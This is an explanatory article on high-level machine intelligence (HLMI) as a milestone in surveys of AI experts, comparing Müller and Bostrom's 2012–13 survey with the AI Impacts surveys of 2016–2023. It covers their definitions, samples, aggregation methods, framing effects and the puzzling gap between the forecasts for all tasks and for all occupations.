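# High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a milestone in surveys of AI experts

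## Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012–13 and the first definition of HLMI

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a milestone in surveys about the future of artificial intelligence. It is roughly the point at which machines can do most or all human work at least as well as people can. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom defined it for a survey they ran from Oxford in 2012 and 2013. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, adopted the term with a stricter definition for its larger surveys from 2016 onwards. The dates AI experts gave in these surveys are among the most quoted forecasts of AI progress.

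A survey of this kind needs a defined event. If a pollster asks when AI will "match humans", one respondent may picture a program that holds a convincing conversation and another a robot that can rewire a house. Their dates may differ by decades even if they agree about every technical question. A shared definition reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, and it gives later readers a standard for checking the forecasts.

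Pollsters then usually ask for probability years instead of a single date. A respondent's 10% year is the year by which she thinks there is a 10% chance that the event will have happened, and her 50% and 90% years are defined the same way. Someone who answers 2025, 2045 and 2100 thinks HLMI is as likely as not to exist by 2045, which is different from predicting that it will arrive that year. The 75 years between her first and last answers show how unsure she is.

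Group medians are also easy to misread. If a group's median 10% year is 2022, half of its members put the chance of HLMI by 2022 at 10% or more. This does not mean that 10% of the members expect HLMI by 2022. In *link will superintelligent machines destroy humanity*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, commenters argued over a claim that about 10% of AI researchers expected human-level machines within ten years. One thought the claim misstated the survey's 10% year, while another thought it was right, based on a different graph in the paper.

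The median and mean of HLMI forecasts can differ greatly. The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, and the mean is their average. If five people give 50% years of 2030, 2035, 2040, 2060 and 3000, the median is 2040, but the mean is 2233, which is far from all five answers. If the last answer were 2070 instead of 3000, the mean would drop to 2047 and the median would still be 2040. HLMI forecasts tend to be lopsided in this way because the dates can be centuries away but can't be in the past. This is a good reason to quote medians, though a median doesn't show how late the latest answers are.

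### The definition

Earlier pollsters had asked about a different event nearly every time. In a 1972 poll, which the AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973, 67 computer scientists split roughly evenly between expecting human-level intelligence in 20 years, in 50 and in more than 50, according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*. At AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 41% of voters said that machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said "never". Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel asked 21 people at a 2009 conference when a machine would pass the Turing test, by passing for a human in conversation. The median year by which they gave this a 50% chance was 2040, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, asked 35 conference participants about "human-level machine intelligence"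 and got a corresponding median of 2050.

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) wanted to survey a larger and more varied group of people than earlier surveys had, and to get answers they could compare with the earlier ones. They defined HLMI as a machine intelligence that can carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical ...".

Müller and Bostrom gave three reasons for this choice. The definition is based on behaviour, which avoids arguments about what intelligence is and whether it can be measured on a single scale. It also avoids referring to a general "human level", which they found elusive and likely to put some experts off. Finally, the term was new, whereas existing labels such as "singularity" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI, meaning AI with broad rather than specialised abilities) would have linked the questionnaire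 to particular camps.

Sandberg and Bostrom had already used the abbreviation HLMI in January 2011, with the H standing for "human". They defined it as a machine that can replace people in "virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that require scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. This definition is stricter than the later one because it covers virtually all tasks rather than most professions, but it may also be looser because it covers only cognitive tasks, and many professions involve physical work. Their respondents' median years were 2028, 2050 and 2150. The last is 75 years later than the corresponding figure from 2012–13, but the two surveys differed in both respondents and definition, and the earlier one had only 35 respondents, so it is impossible to tell which difference caused the gap.

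Müller and Bostrom wrote that, in hindsight, they might have done better to specify "most" in their definition of HLMI, and to state whether they meant most professions or the professions that most working people do. A machine that could handle thousands of small specialised occupations, but could not drive, clean, nurse or wait at tables, might meet the first standard but not the second. Critics have since extended this into a general complaint that HLMI is vague.

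In *Superintelligence*, the book that made the survey famous, Bostrom (2014) cites the same definition almost word for word but calls it "human-level machine intelligence", a phrase that Müller and Bostrom had deliberately left out of the questionnaire. The respondents gave dates for "high-level" machine intelligence, so anyone who quotes their answers as dates for "human-level AI" is using a term the respondents did not see. The date given for the survey also varies, because a three-page version, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2014), came out two years before the full account.

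### Who answered, and what they forecast

Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people from four groups:

- PT-AI: participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller had organised. Most were theorists, and many took a critical view of large claims about AI.
- AGI: participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence at Oxford in December 2012. Most did technical work, and they shared the view that AI research should return to the pursuit of general intelligence.
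- EETN: members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers.
- TOP100: the hundred most-cited living authors in AI, by Microsoft's academic search engine.

The questionnaire opened with a question about which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, partly to make respondents think about what HLMI would require before they named a date. For the main question, respondents were to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" and, for each of the three probabilities, pick a year between 2012 and 5000 or tick "never".

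| Group | Responses / invited | Median 10% year | Median 50% year | Median 90% year | Mean 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 / 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 2092 |
| AGI | 72 / 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 2073 |
| EETN | 26 / 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 2097 |
| TOP100 | 29 / 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 2072 |
| All | 170 / 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 2081 |

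The 170 is a count of responses. Someone who belonged to two groups got one questionnaire, but Müller and Bostrom counted the answer in both, so the number of people may be a little smaller. The combined 10% year, 2022, is also the year that the median respondent to the 1972 poll had picked for human-level intelligence, according to a calculation in AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism*.

The widely quoted 50% year, 2040, is the median of all responses combined. The two groups of established AI researchers, TOP100 and EETN, both had a median of 2050. The combined median is earlier because every response counts equally, and 115 of the 170 came from the two conference groups, PT-AI and AGI. The AGI conferences alone supplied 72 responses, about half of which gave 2040 or earlier. Together with the early minority in each of the other groups, these brought the combined median down to 2040. PT-AI's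 own median was 2048, close to that of the professional groups, so the earlier combined figure is mainly due to the AGI participants. The average of the four group medians, which weights each group equally, is 2047. Müller and Bostrom wrote "2040–2050" in their abstract, which is a fairer summary than the single year.

The mean of the 50% answers is 2081, forty-one years after the median, because some participants gave dates centuries away. The means for the AGI participants (2073) and the most-cited authors (2072) are a year apart, although their medians are ten years apart. The closeness of the means is weak evidence that the two groups agree, because in a group of 29, moving one person's answer a thousand years later shifts the mean by 34 years.

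The averages leave out "never" answers. Two people (1.2%) ticked "never" for the 10% year, seven (4.1%) for the 50% year and 28 (16.5%) for the 90% year. The omission matters mainly for the 90% year. Because "never" is later than any date, those answers could have been ranked last, and the median would then have been at about the 60th percentile of the dated answers instead of their midpoint. The published 2075 is therefore somewhat too early as a summary of what all the respondents thought. In the question about research approaches, 17.8% ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", far more than the 4.1% who ruled out a 50% year, so a fair number of people must have either dated an event they had just called unreachable or skipped the dates.

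Müller and Bostrom also asked respondents to suppose that HLMI exists and to estimate the chance of superintelligence, meaning machine intelligence that greatly surpasses every human in most professions, within two years and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 75%. The groups disagreed much more about this than about when HLMI would arrive. For the thirty-year period, the median was 90% among AGI participants, but 60% for PT-AI, 55% for EETN and 50% for the most-cited authors, all three well below the combined median.

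### How Bostrom used the figures

In the first chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom printed the table of medians and told readers to take the numbers "with some grains of salt", since the samples were small and might not represent experts in general. He also gave the estimates of Nils Nilsson, a veteran AI researcher and historian of the field, who had said 2030, 2050 and 2100 in an interview. For the step to superintelligence, he showed the most-cited authors' answers next to the combined ones, which makes the gap between 50% and 75% visible.

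He also disagreed with the respondents, writing that the medians put too little probability on late dates. A 10% chance that HLMI would still not exist by 2075, "or even 2100", seemed to him too low, even assuming that science continues undisturbed. He thought it more likely than the respondents did that superintelligence would follow soon after HLMI. He drew what he called a weak conclusion from the surveys, that it may be reasonable to give HLMI a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century and a non-trivial chance of arriving considerably sooner or much later, and the book's argument depends on little more than this.

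### The dispute over the sample

Critics doubted that these 170 responses represented the opinion of the field. One respondent, J. Mark Bishop, wrote in the comments box that he suspected "an over-optimistic bias" unless the sample came from a broad range of engineers who actually work in AI (PT-AI, *Questionnaire Experts Comments*). Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, pointed out that only 29 of the responses came from leading experts. He added that the largest group had chosen to work on general intelligence, might be expected to think it was near, and had been the keenest to reply.

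Sceptics may also have stayed away. Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher best known for arguing that AI would fail, had been a keynote speaker at PT-AI, but he refused to take part, saying "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." To measure this effect, Müller and Bostrom randomly selected 28 people who had not replied, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and pressed them by personal email to respond. Three did. The two from TOP100 expected HLMI sooner than their group did, with a 50% year 25 years before its median, and the one from PT-AI fell between that group's median and its mean. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents were more sceptical, but conceded that the sample was too small for a confident judgment. It can hardly support any judgment, because 25 of the 28 still did not reply, and people who yield to a second request are probably not the ones who,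 like Dreyfus, think the survey isn't worth answering. The check also could not address Walsh's complaint, which concerns who was invited.

In March 2016, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 193 of its fellows, members honoured for long and significant work in the field, on behalf of Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI. The single question was when "we will achieve Superintelligence", in Bostrom's sense of an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose "never". Etzioni presented these results in *MIT Technology Review* as evidence that few experts consider AI a threat to humanity.

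The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the AI researcher Stuart Russell answered Etzioni in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They objected that Etzioni had not asked about threats, whereas Müller and Bostrom had. They pointed out that more than half of the most-cited authors who replied to Müller and Bostrom saw at least a 15% chance that the outcome would be bad or extremely bad. Russell had himself chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll but was still worried. Dafoe and Russell also argued that the dates from the two surveys agree.

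They are largely right about the dates. The median respondent of 2012–13 gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2040 and superintelligence only a 10% chance within two years of that. Someone with those views, asked in 2016 about superintelligence, should answer "more than 25 years", as two thirds of the fellows did. The "never" answers fit less well, since 25% of the fellows chose "never", compared with 16.5% in the earlier survey even when the question was when HLMI would reach a 90% chance. But superintelligence is a higher bar than HLMI, and Etzioni offered only four possible answers. His poll was about a different milestone and was too coarse to settle whether a better sample would have given later dates for HLMI.

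In early 2017 Walsh ran a much closer test of how the choice of respondents affected Müller and Bostrom's median of 2040. He put their definition and the same three probabilities to 200 authors from two leading AI conferences, 101 robotics experts, and several hundred readers of a news article about a poker-playing program. The median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 among the AI authors, 2065 among the roboticists, and 2039 among the readers. The 2040 figure is thus close to the readers' estimate and some two decades earlier than the specialists'. Some of that difference may come from the questionnaire, since Walsh offered a short list of dates instead of a free choice of year and asked about HLMI only after respondents had judged whether 70 occupations were at risk of automation. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey had said 2050, about halfway between 2040 and 2061,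 so the weight of the AGI conferences in their pool can account for around half of that gap. The other half must have another cause, whether the questionnaire, the four years between the surveys, or a difference between eminent and ordinary authors.

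## The AI Impacts surveys: a stricter definition and its forecasts

Most of Müller and Bostrom's respondents came from conferences on the theory of AI and on general intelligence. In 2016 AI Impacts instead asked researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences about HLMI, and used a stricter definition. Katja Grace, who led that survey, ran it again with colleagues in 2022 and 2023. Almost all the questions stayed the same, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the three sets of answers are easier to compare with each other than with earlier surveys.

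### The stricter definition

In these surveys, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The team started from Müller and Bostrom's definition and deliberately made it more demanding, as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, explains. Nearly every phrase raises the bar:

- "Every task" replaces "most human professions". Under the old wording, HLMI could arrive while machines still failed at a large minority of professions. Under the new one, a single task that people still do better is enough to postpone it, and that task may be physical, such as wiring a house.
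- "Better" replaces "at least as well as", so a tie no longer counts. The new wording also drops the "typical human" and doesn't say whether machines must beat the average worker or the best one.
- "More cheaply" is new. A machine that translated contracts perfectly at ten times a translator's wage could have counted towards HLMI in 2012–13, but not in 2016.
- "Unaided" rules out a system that needs a person to check or finish its work. The older definition didn't mention help.

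Two further instructions limit what the definition demands. Respondents were told to ignore aspects of a task in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury. They were also told to "think feasibility, not adoption", meaning they should estimate when machines could do the work, even if employers, regulators or customers would take decades longer to let them. The 2012–13 definition also concerned what a machine can do, so this second instruction doesn't make HLMI harder to reach, but it does tell respondents to leave out a delay that some of them might otherwise have added.

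The surveys' second milestone, full automation of labor (FAOL), concerns all occupations instead of all tasks, but it comes with the same instruction to disregard adoption. Readers of the results easily overlook this instruction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), for example, describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

AI Impacts kept, word for word, the older questionnaire's assumption that science continues without "major negative disruption". A respondent who fears a world war in the 2030s should therefore leave that risk out of her answer. All the HLMI dates depend on this assumption, so an unconditional forecast should be somewhat later. It is unclear whether a deliberate halt to AI development would count as a "negative disruption", and respondents may have read the phrase differently.

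### The samples

In 2016 the team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published the year before at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) responded. The 2022 survey went to a random half of the researchers who had published at the same conferences, and 738 (17%) responded.

For the 2023 survey, the team added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and wrote to everyone whose address it could find. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 2,778 people responded (15%). In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) said they believed this was the largest survey of AI researchers up to then.

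To keep the questionnaire short, the surveys gave each person a random selection of questions. The HLMI forecasts therefore come from only some of the respondents: 259 in 2016, 461 in 2022 and 1,714 in 2023.

### From individual answers to one forecast

Müller and Bostrom reported the median of their respondents' 50% years. AI Impacts' headline dates come from a different calculation, which has three steps.

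Each respondent first gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10% chance within 8 years, 50% within 25 and 90% within 70. The analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's three points. They use a gamma curve, which starts at zero today, rises, and levels off towards 100%, often with a long tail of late dates. Two numbers determine its shape, so it usually can't pass through all three points exactly, and the analysts choose the curve for which the squared gaps are smallest. Finally, they average the curves. If $F_i(t)$ is the probability that person $i$'s curve gives to HLMI within $t$ years, the aggregate forecast for $n$ people is

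$$\bar F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t)$$

and the group's 50% year is the year in which $\bar F(t)$ reaches one half.

An invented group of three shows how this differs from a median. Suppose their curves give HLMI these chances:

| | By year 15 | By year 20 | By year 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 65% | 80% | 90% |
| Person B | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Person C | 4% | 5% | 7% |
| Average | 39.7% | 48.3% | 55.7% |

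The average passes 50% at about year 21. Person B, the middle respondent, reaches 50% at year 15, the date Müller and Bostrom's method would have given. The average is six years later because it includes C's doubts, which don't affect the median.

But C's influence is limited. If she had answered 0% throughout, the aggregate would have reached 50% only slightly later, at about year 22 or 23. Averaging the curves therefore takes account of sceptics without letting a few remote dates dominate, as they can when the 50% years themselves are averaged. With this method the team could also keep the "never" answers, which Müller and Bostrom had left out of their averages. In 2023 the analysts entered "never" as 100 million years.

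A confident minority can make the aggregate 10% year early, even if the typical respondent's 10% year is much later. The average reaches 10% if everyone gives HLMI a 10% chance, but also if a tenth of the group is certain and everyone else says zero. In a report published by AI Impacts (2024), Tom Adamczewski examined how best to analyse these forecasts.

### What the respondents forecast

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
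|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

The forecast year for a 50% chance of HLMI barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, while the year for a 10% chance became four years later. In the 2023 survey, about fourteen months after the 2022 one, the year for a 50% chance was thirteen years earlier.

The wider range of venues in 2023 doesn't explain this shift. Grace and colleagues compared respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those who had not, and the two groups' 50% years for HLMI were about three months apart. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. In a test that set aside the most extreme answers, the average 50% date had moved about 12.5 years closer, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4. The test covered only respondents who had named years for fixed probabilities.

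The most plausible remaining cause is that researchers changed their minds. Grace and colleagues describe the period between the surveys as eventful, with the launch of OpenAI's ChatGPT and two widely publicized open letters on the dangers of AI. The survey can't show how much researchers were influenced by the new systems and how much by the public debate about them.

Individual forecasts also differed widely, which the smooth aggregate curve does not show. The confidence band around the curve is narrower for 2023 than for 2022, but only because the larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the average; individual forecasts did not converge. Respondents may not have realised how much they disagreed. Of 671 people asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, only 10% said "a lot".

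The team also estimated the date indirectly. It asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time, then extrapolated at the same pace. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years from the direct question in 2023. This is modest support at best because, as Grace and colleagues point out, nobody knows what share of AI's subfields would have to reach human level before machines could do every task.

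According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, earlier surveys used easier milestones and so should have produced earlier dates if all else was equal. The move from Müller and Bostrom's 2040 to 2061 fits that expectation, but the respondents and the method of calculation also changed, so it is unclear how much the stricter definition mattered.

Walsh's survey of early 2017 makes the definition look less important. His two groups of specialists had medians of 2061 and 2065, against 2057 for AI Impacts' respondents in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* calls Walsh's question "almost identical" and treats the match as a sign that experts outside machine learning hold similar views. But Walsh used Müller and Bostrom's easier definition, so his specialists should have given clearly earlier dates than people asked about every task. Instead, they gave slightly later ones. Other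 differences between the surveys may have cancelled out the effect of the definition, or many respondents may answer a general question about human-level AI and pay little attention to the exact words.

### Two ways of asking for a date

The surveys ask for the three year-probability pairs using one of two framings, and each respondent gets the same framing throughout. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents give the years by which they think the milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. In the fixed-years framing, they estimate the chance of reaching it within set periods. For HLMI in 2023, the longest period was 40 years instead of the 50 used elsewhere, because the team kept an error from an earlier questionnaire to make the results comparable.

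Someone who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years should reveal this under either framing, but in practice the answers differ a great deal. In 2023 the forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years (about 2040) in the fixed-probabilities group and 34 years (about 2057) in the fixed-years group. The fixed-years framing also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. Earlier forecasting research had found similar framing effects but did not clearly show which framing is more accurate, so the team combined the two.

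The 2047 date therefore depends partly on giving each framing to half of the respondents. If everyone had received the fixed-probabilities version, the 2023 headline date would have been about 2040. Müller and Bostrom used only that version, which is another reason to doubt that the definition alone explains the gap between their date and the 2016 one.

The shift between 2022 and 2023 holds despite the framing effect, because both surveys mixed the framings in the same way. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, is shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

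### Differences between regions

In the 2016 survey, respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while those who took it in North America gave it the same chance within 74 years. The medians for the two largest national groups were 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. Seniority and citation counts didn't predict when respondents expected HLMI. The place of a first degree is only a proxy for where someone comes from, and many of the researchers from Asia were studying or working elsewhere by the time they answered.

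The 2023 survey again found that researchers educated in Asia forecast earlier dates, by 11 years. The gap has probably shrunk, but by less than the two figures suggest, because the 44-year gap in 2016 was between Asia and North America, the most distant pair, while the 2023 figure compares Asia with all other regions combined. Neither survey established why the regions differ.

### Who responds

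About 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part, and some refused on principle, as Hubert Dreyfus had in 2012–13. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective. He objected to the questions about human extinction, but if researchers who dislike such questions also tend to expect HLMI later than others do, their absence makes the HLMI forecast too early.

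The team had tried to prevent this. Its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", although it also named the organisers and linked to past surveys, so recipients could find out more. After a pilot in which payment clearly raised the response rate, the team offered every participant $50 or an equivalent reward. It also sent at least four reminders.

Few people quit the 2023 survey once they had seen the questions. Of the 3,270 people who opened it, 492 answered nothing, and 95% of the rest finished. The completion rate in 2022 was only 73%. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace argues that a 15% response rate is typical or better for such a survey. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26% but an expected rate of around 10% for invitation lists of over 20,000 people.

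To check whether the sample was representative, the team also used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the overall rate. These imbalances are sizeable, but most of the characteristics the team checked had no significant link to the dates people gave for HLMI.

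Region is the exception. People educated in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate and expected HLMI sooner, so a balanced sample would have given a slightly earlier date. The two groups' forecasts differed by 11 years, so raising the Asia-educated share of the HLMI answers from about 39% to 46% would make the average roughly a year earlier.

Opinions are harder to check than demographics. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would be developed, so enthusiasts for the subject probably didn't dominate the sample. Grace's best argument in the AI Impacts FAQ is that respondents who had thought little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster as the whole group, 5%. That is good evidence about the extinction figure, but it doesn't test the HLMI dates.

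Grace concedes that some non-response bias probably remains, and suggests paying a subset of people much more than $50 to see whether the answers change. Until someone tries this, the views of the 85% who did not respond must largely be inferred. If they expected HLMI ten years later than the respondents on average, a complete survey would have given a date more than eight years later. None of the checks suggests a difference that large, though they did not measure it directly.

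### The 2024 survey

Grace ran the survey a fourth time in 2024 and wrote in the October 2025 FAQ that the results were "coming soon". As of May 2026, the AI Impacts blog listed no results, and no HLMI or FAOL figures from that survey had appeared elsewhere. In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one of its kind. The 2047 date therefore reflects what researchers thought in October 2023, less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT.

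## The gap between forecasts for all tasks and for all occupations

The 2047 date for HLMI comes from respondents who were asked about tasks. AI Impacts asked another randomly chosen group about occupations, and that group's aggregate forecast did not reach 50% until 2116. The two questions are nearly equivalent, so the dates should be close. The 2016 and 2022 surveys produced similar gaps, and nobody has established the cause.

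### The question about occupations

Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for any occupation, machines could be built to "carry out the task better and ..." than people. The instructions about human advantages and feasibility are the same as for HLMI.

The FAOL question, which covers all occupations, comes at the end of a series. Respondents first forecast when machines could take over four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then name an existing occupation that they expect to be among the last to become automatable, and forecast that too. The HLMI question is not part of such a series.

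| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% year for HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% year for FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap in years | 77 | 104 | 69 |
| 10% year for HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 10% year for FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Gap in years | 11 | 21 | 10 |
| Responses about FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |

Grace and colleagues give the 2016 survey's date for FAOL as 2138 in a table but as 2136 in their text. The discrepancy probably comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which gives 120 years in its abstract and 122 in its body. If the date is 2136, the 2016 gap is 75 years instead of 77.

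The FAOL forecast has also been much less stable than the HLMI one. Its predicted date rose by 26 years between the first two surveys and fell by 48 between the last two, while the HLMI date changed by one year and then thirteen. Small samples probably account for some of this. Grace and colleagues tested the change from 2022 to 2023 among respondents who had named years for fixed probabilities. The average 50% date for FAOL moved about 38 years earlier, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 62. The shift is unlikely to be chance, but its size is very uncertain.

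### Why FAOL should not come later

If every occupation is either one complicated task or a collection of tasks, then machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can do the same for every occupation. HLMI therefore implies FAOL, so FAOL can't come later. It could come first, because some tasks may not belong to any occupation. Anyone with consistent beliefs should give FAOL at least as high a probability as HLMI of arriving by any given year.

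In its broadest meaning, "every task" includes deciding what work to do. A hospital manager's job therefore still consists of tasks, even though she chooses what to do as well as doing it. In the definition of FAOL, "the task" likewise means carrying out a whole occupation. Grace and colleagues write that HLMI seems either to imply that FAOL has already happened or to suggest that it is close.

The aggregate forecasts rest on fitted curves, but the gap is just as plain in the raw answers. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the median answers separately for the two framings. In the table below, the years come from the fixed-probabilities group and the percentages from the fixed-years group:

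| Milestone (2016 medians) | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 75% |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 60% |
| Surgeon | 30 | 20% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 1% |
| An occupation among the last to be automated | 100 | 0% |
| All occupations (FAOL) | 90 | 0.01% |
| All tasks (HLMI) | 40 | 10% |

The median chance within 20 years was a thousand times higher for HLMI than for FAOL. In the other framing, the two were 50 years apart. That difference was also 50 years in 2023, when the medians were 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL, according to Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

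The gap also appears in forecasts for single occupations. In 2016, respondents expected the automation of AI researchers to come later than HLMI in both framings, although AI research surely consists of tasks. In 2023, the aggregate forecasts for AI researchers and surgeons were both later than the one for HLMI.

Even the answers within the occupation series are inconsistent. The 2016 medians put the automation of all occupations 90 years away but the automation of one of the last occupations 100 years away. Among respondents who took their first degree in Asia, the aggregate forecast was 104 years for all occupations and 109 for AI researchers alone, according to the supplementary tables of *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* The differences and the groups were small, so the inconsistencies may be noise. Even so, they are a reason not to treat dates a century away as careful calculations.

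### A disruption that only one group ruled out

Grace and colleagues write, "We do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts." They point out that if the two questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, but that other differences between the questions may have mattered. One difference is that only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". A respondent who expects a devastating war could therefore give an early date for HLMI and a late one for FAOL without contradicting herself, because she has to ignore the war only when forecasting HLMI.

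How likely would disruption have to be? Let $N$ stand for no major disruption in the next 20 years. Since HLMI implies FAOL,

$$P(\text{FAOL}) \;\ge\; P(N)\,P(\text{FAOL}\mid N) \;\ge\; P(N)\,P(\text{HLMI}\mid N)$$

and therefore

$$P(N) \;\le\; \frac{P(\text{FAOL})}{P(\text{HLMI}\mid N)}$$

With the 2016 medians, the right-hand side is 0.01% divided by 10%, or 0.1%. Respondents would have needed to assign at least a 99.9% chance to a major disruption by 2036. This figure is only illustrative, because the two medians come from different people and it's possible that no one held both views.

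Averages are safer to combine in this way than medians, and Adamczewski reports them for 2023. The average chance within 20 years was 12.3% for FAOL and 34.7% for HLMI. Explaining that gap still requires about a 65% chance of disruption, averaged with more weight on the people who thought HLMI more likely. For the first ten years, the averages were 6.0% and 18.3%, which require about a 67% chance.

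AI researchers are unlikely to have been this pessimistic. The questions about single occupations also lack the no-disruption assumption, and the median respondent in 2016 gave truck driving a 75% chance of becoming automatable within 20 years. If respondents also thought disruption was nearly certain in that period, most of them would have had to expect it to happen only after machines could drive trucks. The missing assumption may explain some of the gap, but it can't plausibly explain most of it.

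### Thinking about adoption anyway

"Full automation of labor" sounds like a description of an economy without workers. Respondents are supposed to think about feasibility, but that instruction is in the definition of an automatable occupation, before the single-occupation forecasts, and they may have forgotten it by the time they reach FAOL. In the AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire, respondents estimate how likely it is that full automation of labor "will happen" within 10, 20 and 50 years, and this wording makes it easy to picture an event in the economy.

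Slow adoption probably influenced some answers about the last few occupations, but it doesn't explain why the gap opens so early in the series. If it were the whole explanation, respondents would be forecasting that people would keep some jobs for another seventy years or so after machines could do every job better and more cheaply. That's possible, since laws and customers' preferences can protect an occupation for a long time. But the delay should also appear in the forecasts for single occupations, and in 2016 the median respondent gave retail sales an even chance of becoming automatable within 13.5 years. The forecast for AI researchers is even harder to explain by slow adoption. It was later than the forecast for all tasks, yet AI laboratories have no obvious reason to wait decades before using a machine that does research better and more cheaply.

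### What respondents take a "task" to be

The argument that HLMI implies FAOL depends on a broad meaning of "task", but respondents may have had a narrower one in mind. Perhaps they thought of tasks as mental work and of occupations as including physical work. In that case, HLMI would require only capable software, while FAOL would also require dexterous robots.

The occupations that respondents named as likely to be among the last automated are evidence against dexterity being the main obstacle. Grace and colleagues sorted the 2023 answers into standard occupational categories. The most common was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56, management with 49, and a group covering the arts, design, entertainment, sports and media with 39. Some healthcare work needs skilled hands, but most of the occupations in these categories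 are not chiefly manual. If dexterity were the main obstacle, construction and repair work should have been near the top.

Respondents may instead have taken "task" to mean something short and well specified, with a clear test of success, such as translating a page or fixing a known bug. This would fit those answers better. Scientists and managers spend much of their time on work that nobody has specified, such as choosing which problem is worth a year's effort. Someone who thinks of tasks narrowly can, without contradiction, expect machines to do every task long before they can do every job. That person would also expect the job of AI researcher to be automated after HLMI, as the respondents did.

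This reading explains the direction of the gap and much of its pattern. It less clearly explains the size, because respondents would have to believe that the step from specified to unspecified work takes half a century or more. If many respondents read "task" narrowly, the headline forecast of 2047 is for something easier than HLMI as defined.

### The questions that came first

People's estimates often shift towards an example they have just considered, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In the occupation series, truck driver and retail salesperson received early dates and should, if anything, make FAOL seem closer. Anchoring towards late dates must therefore come from AI researcher and the occupation that respondents chose themselves.

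In 2016, the median forecasts for the chosen occupation were 50, 100 and 200 years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of automation. For FAOL, they were 50, 90 and 200 years. Many respondents seem to have carried over their previous answer.

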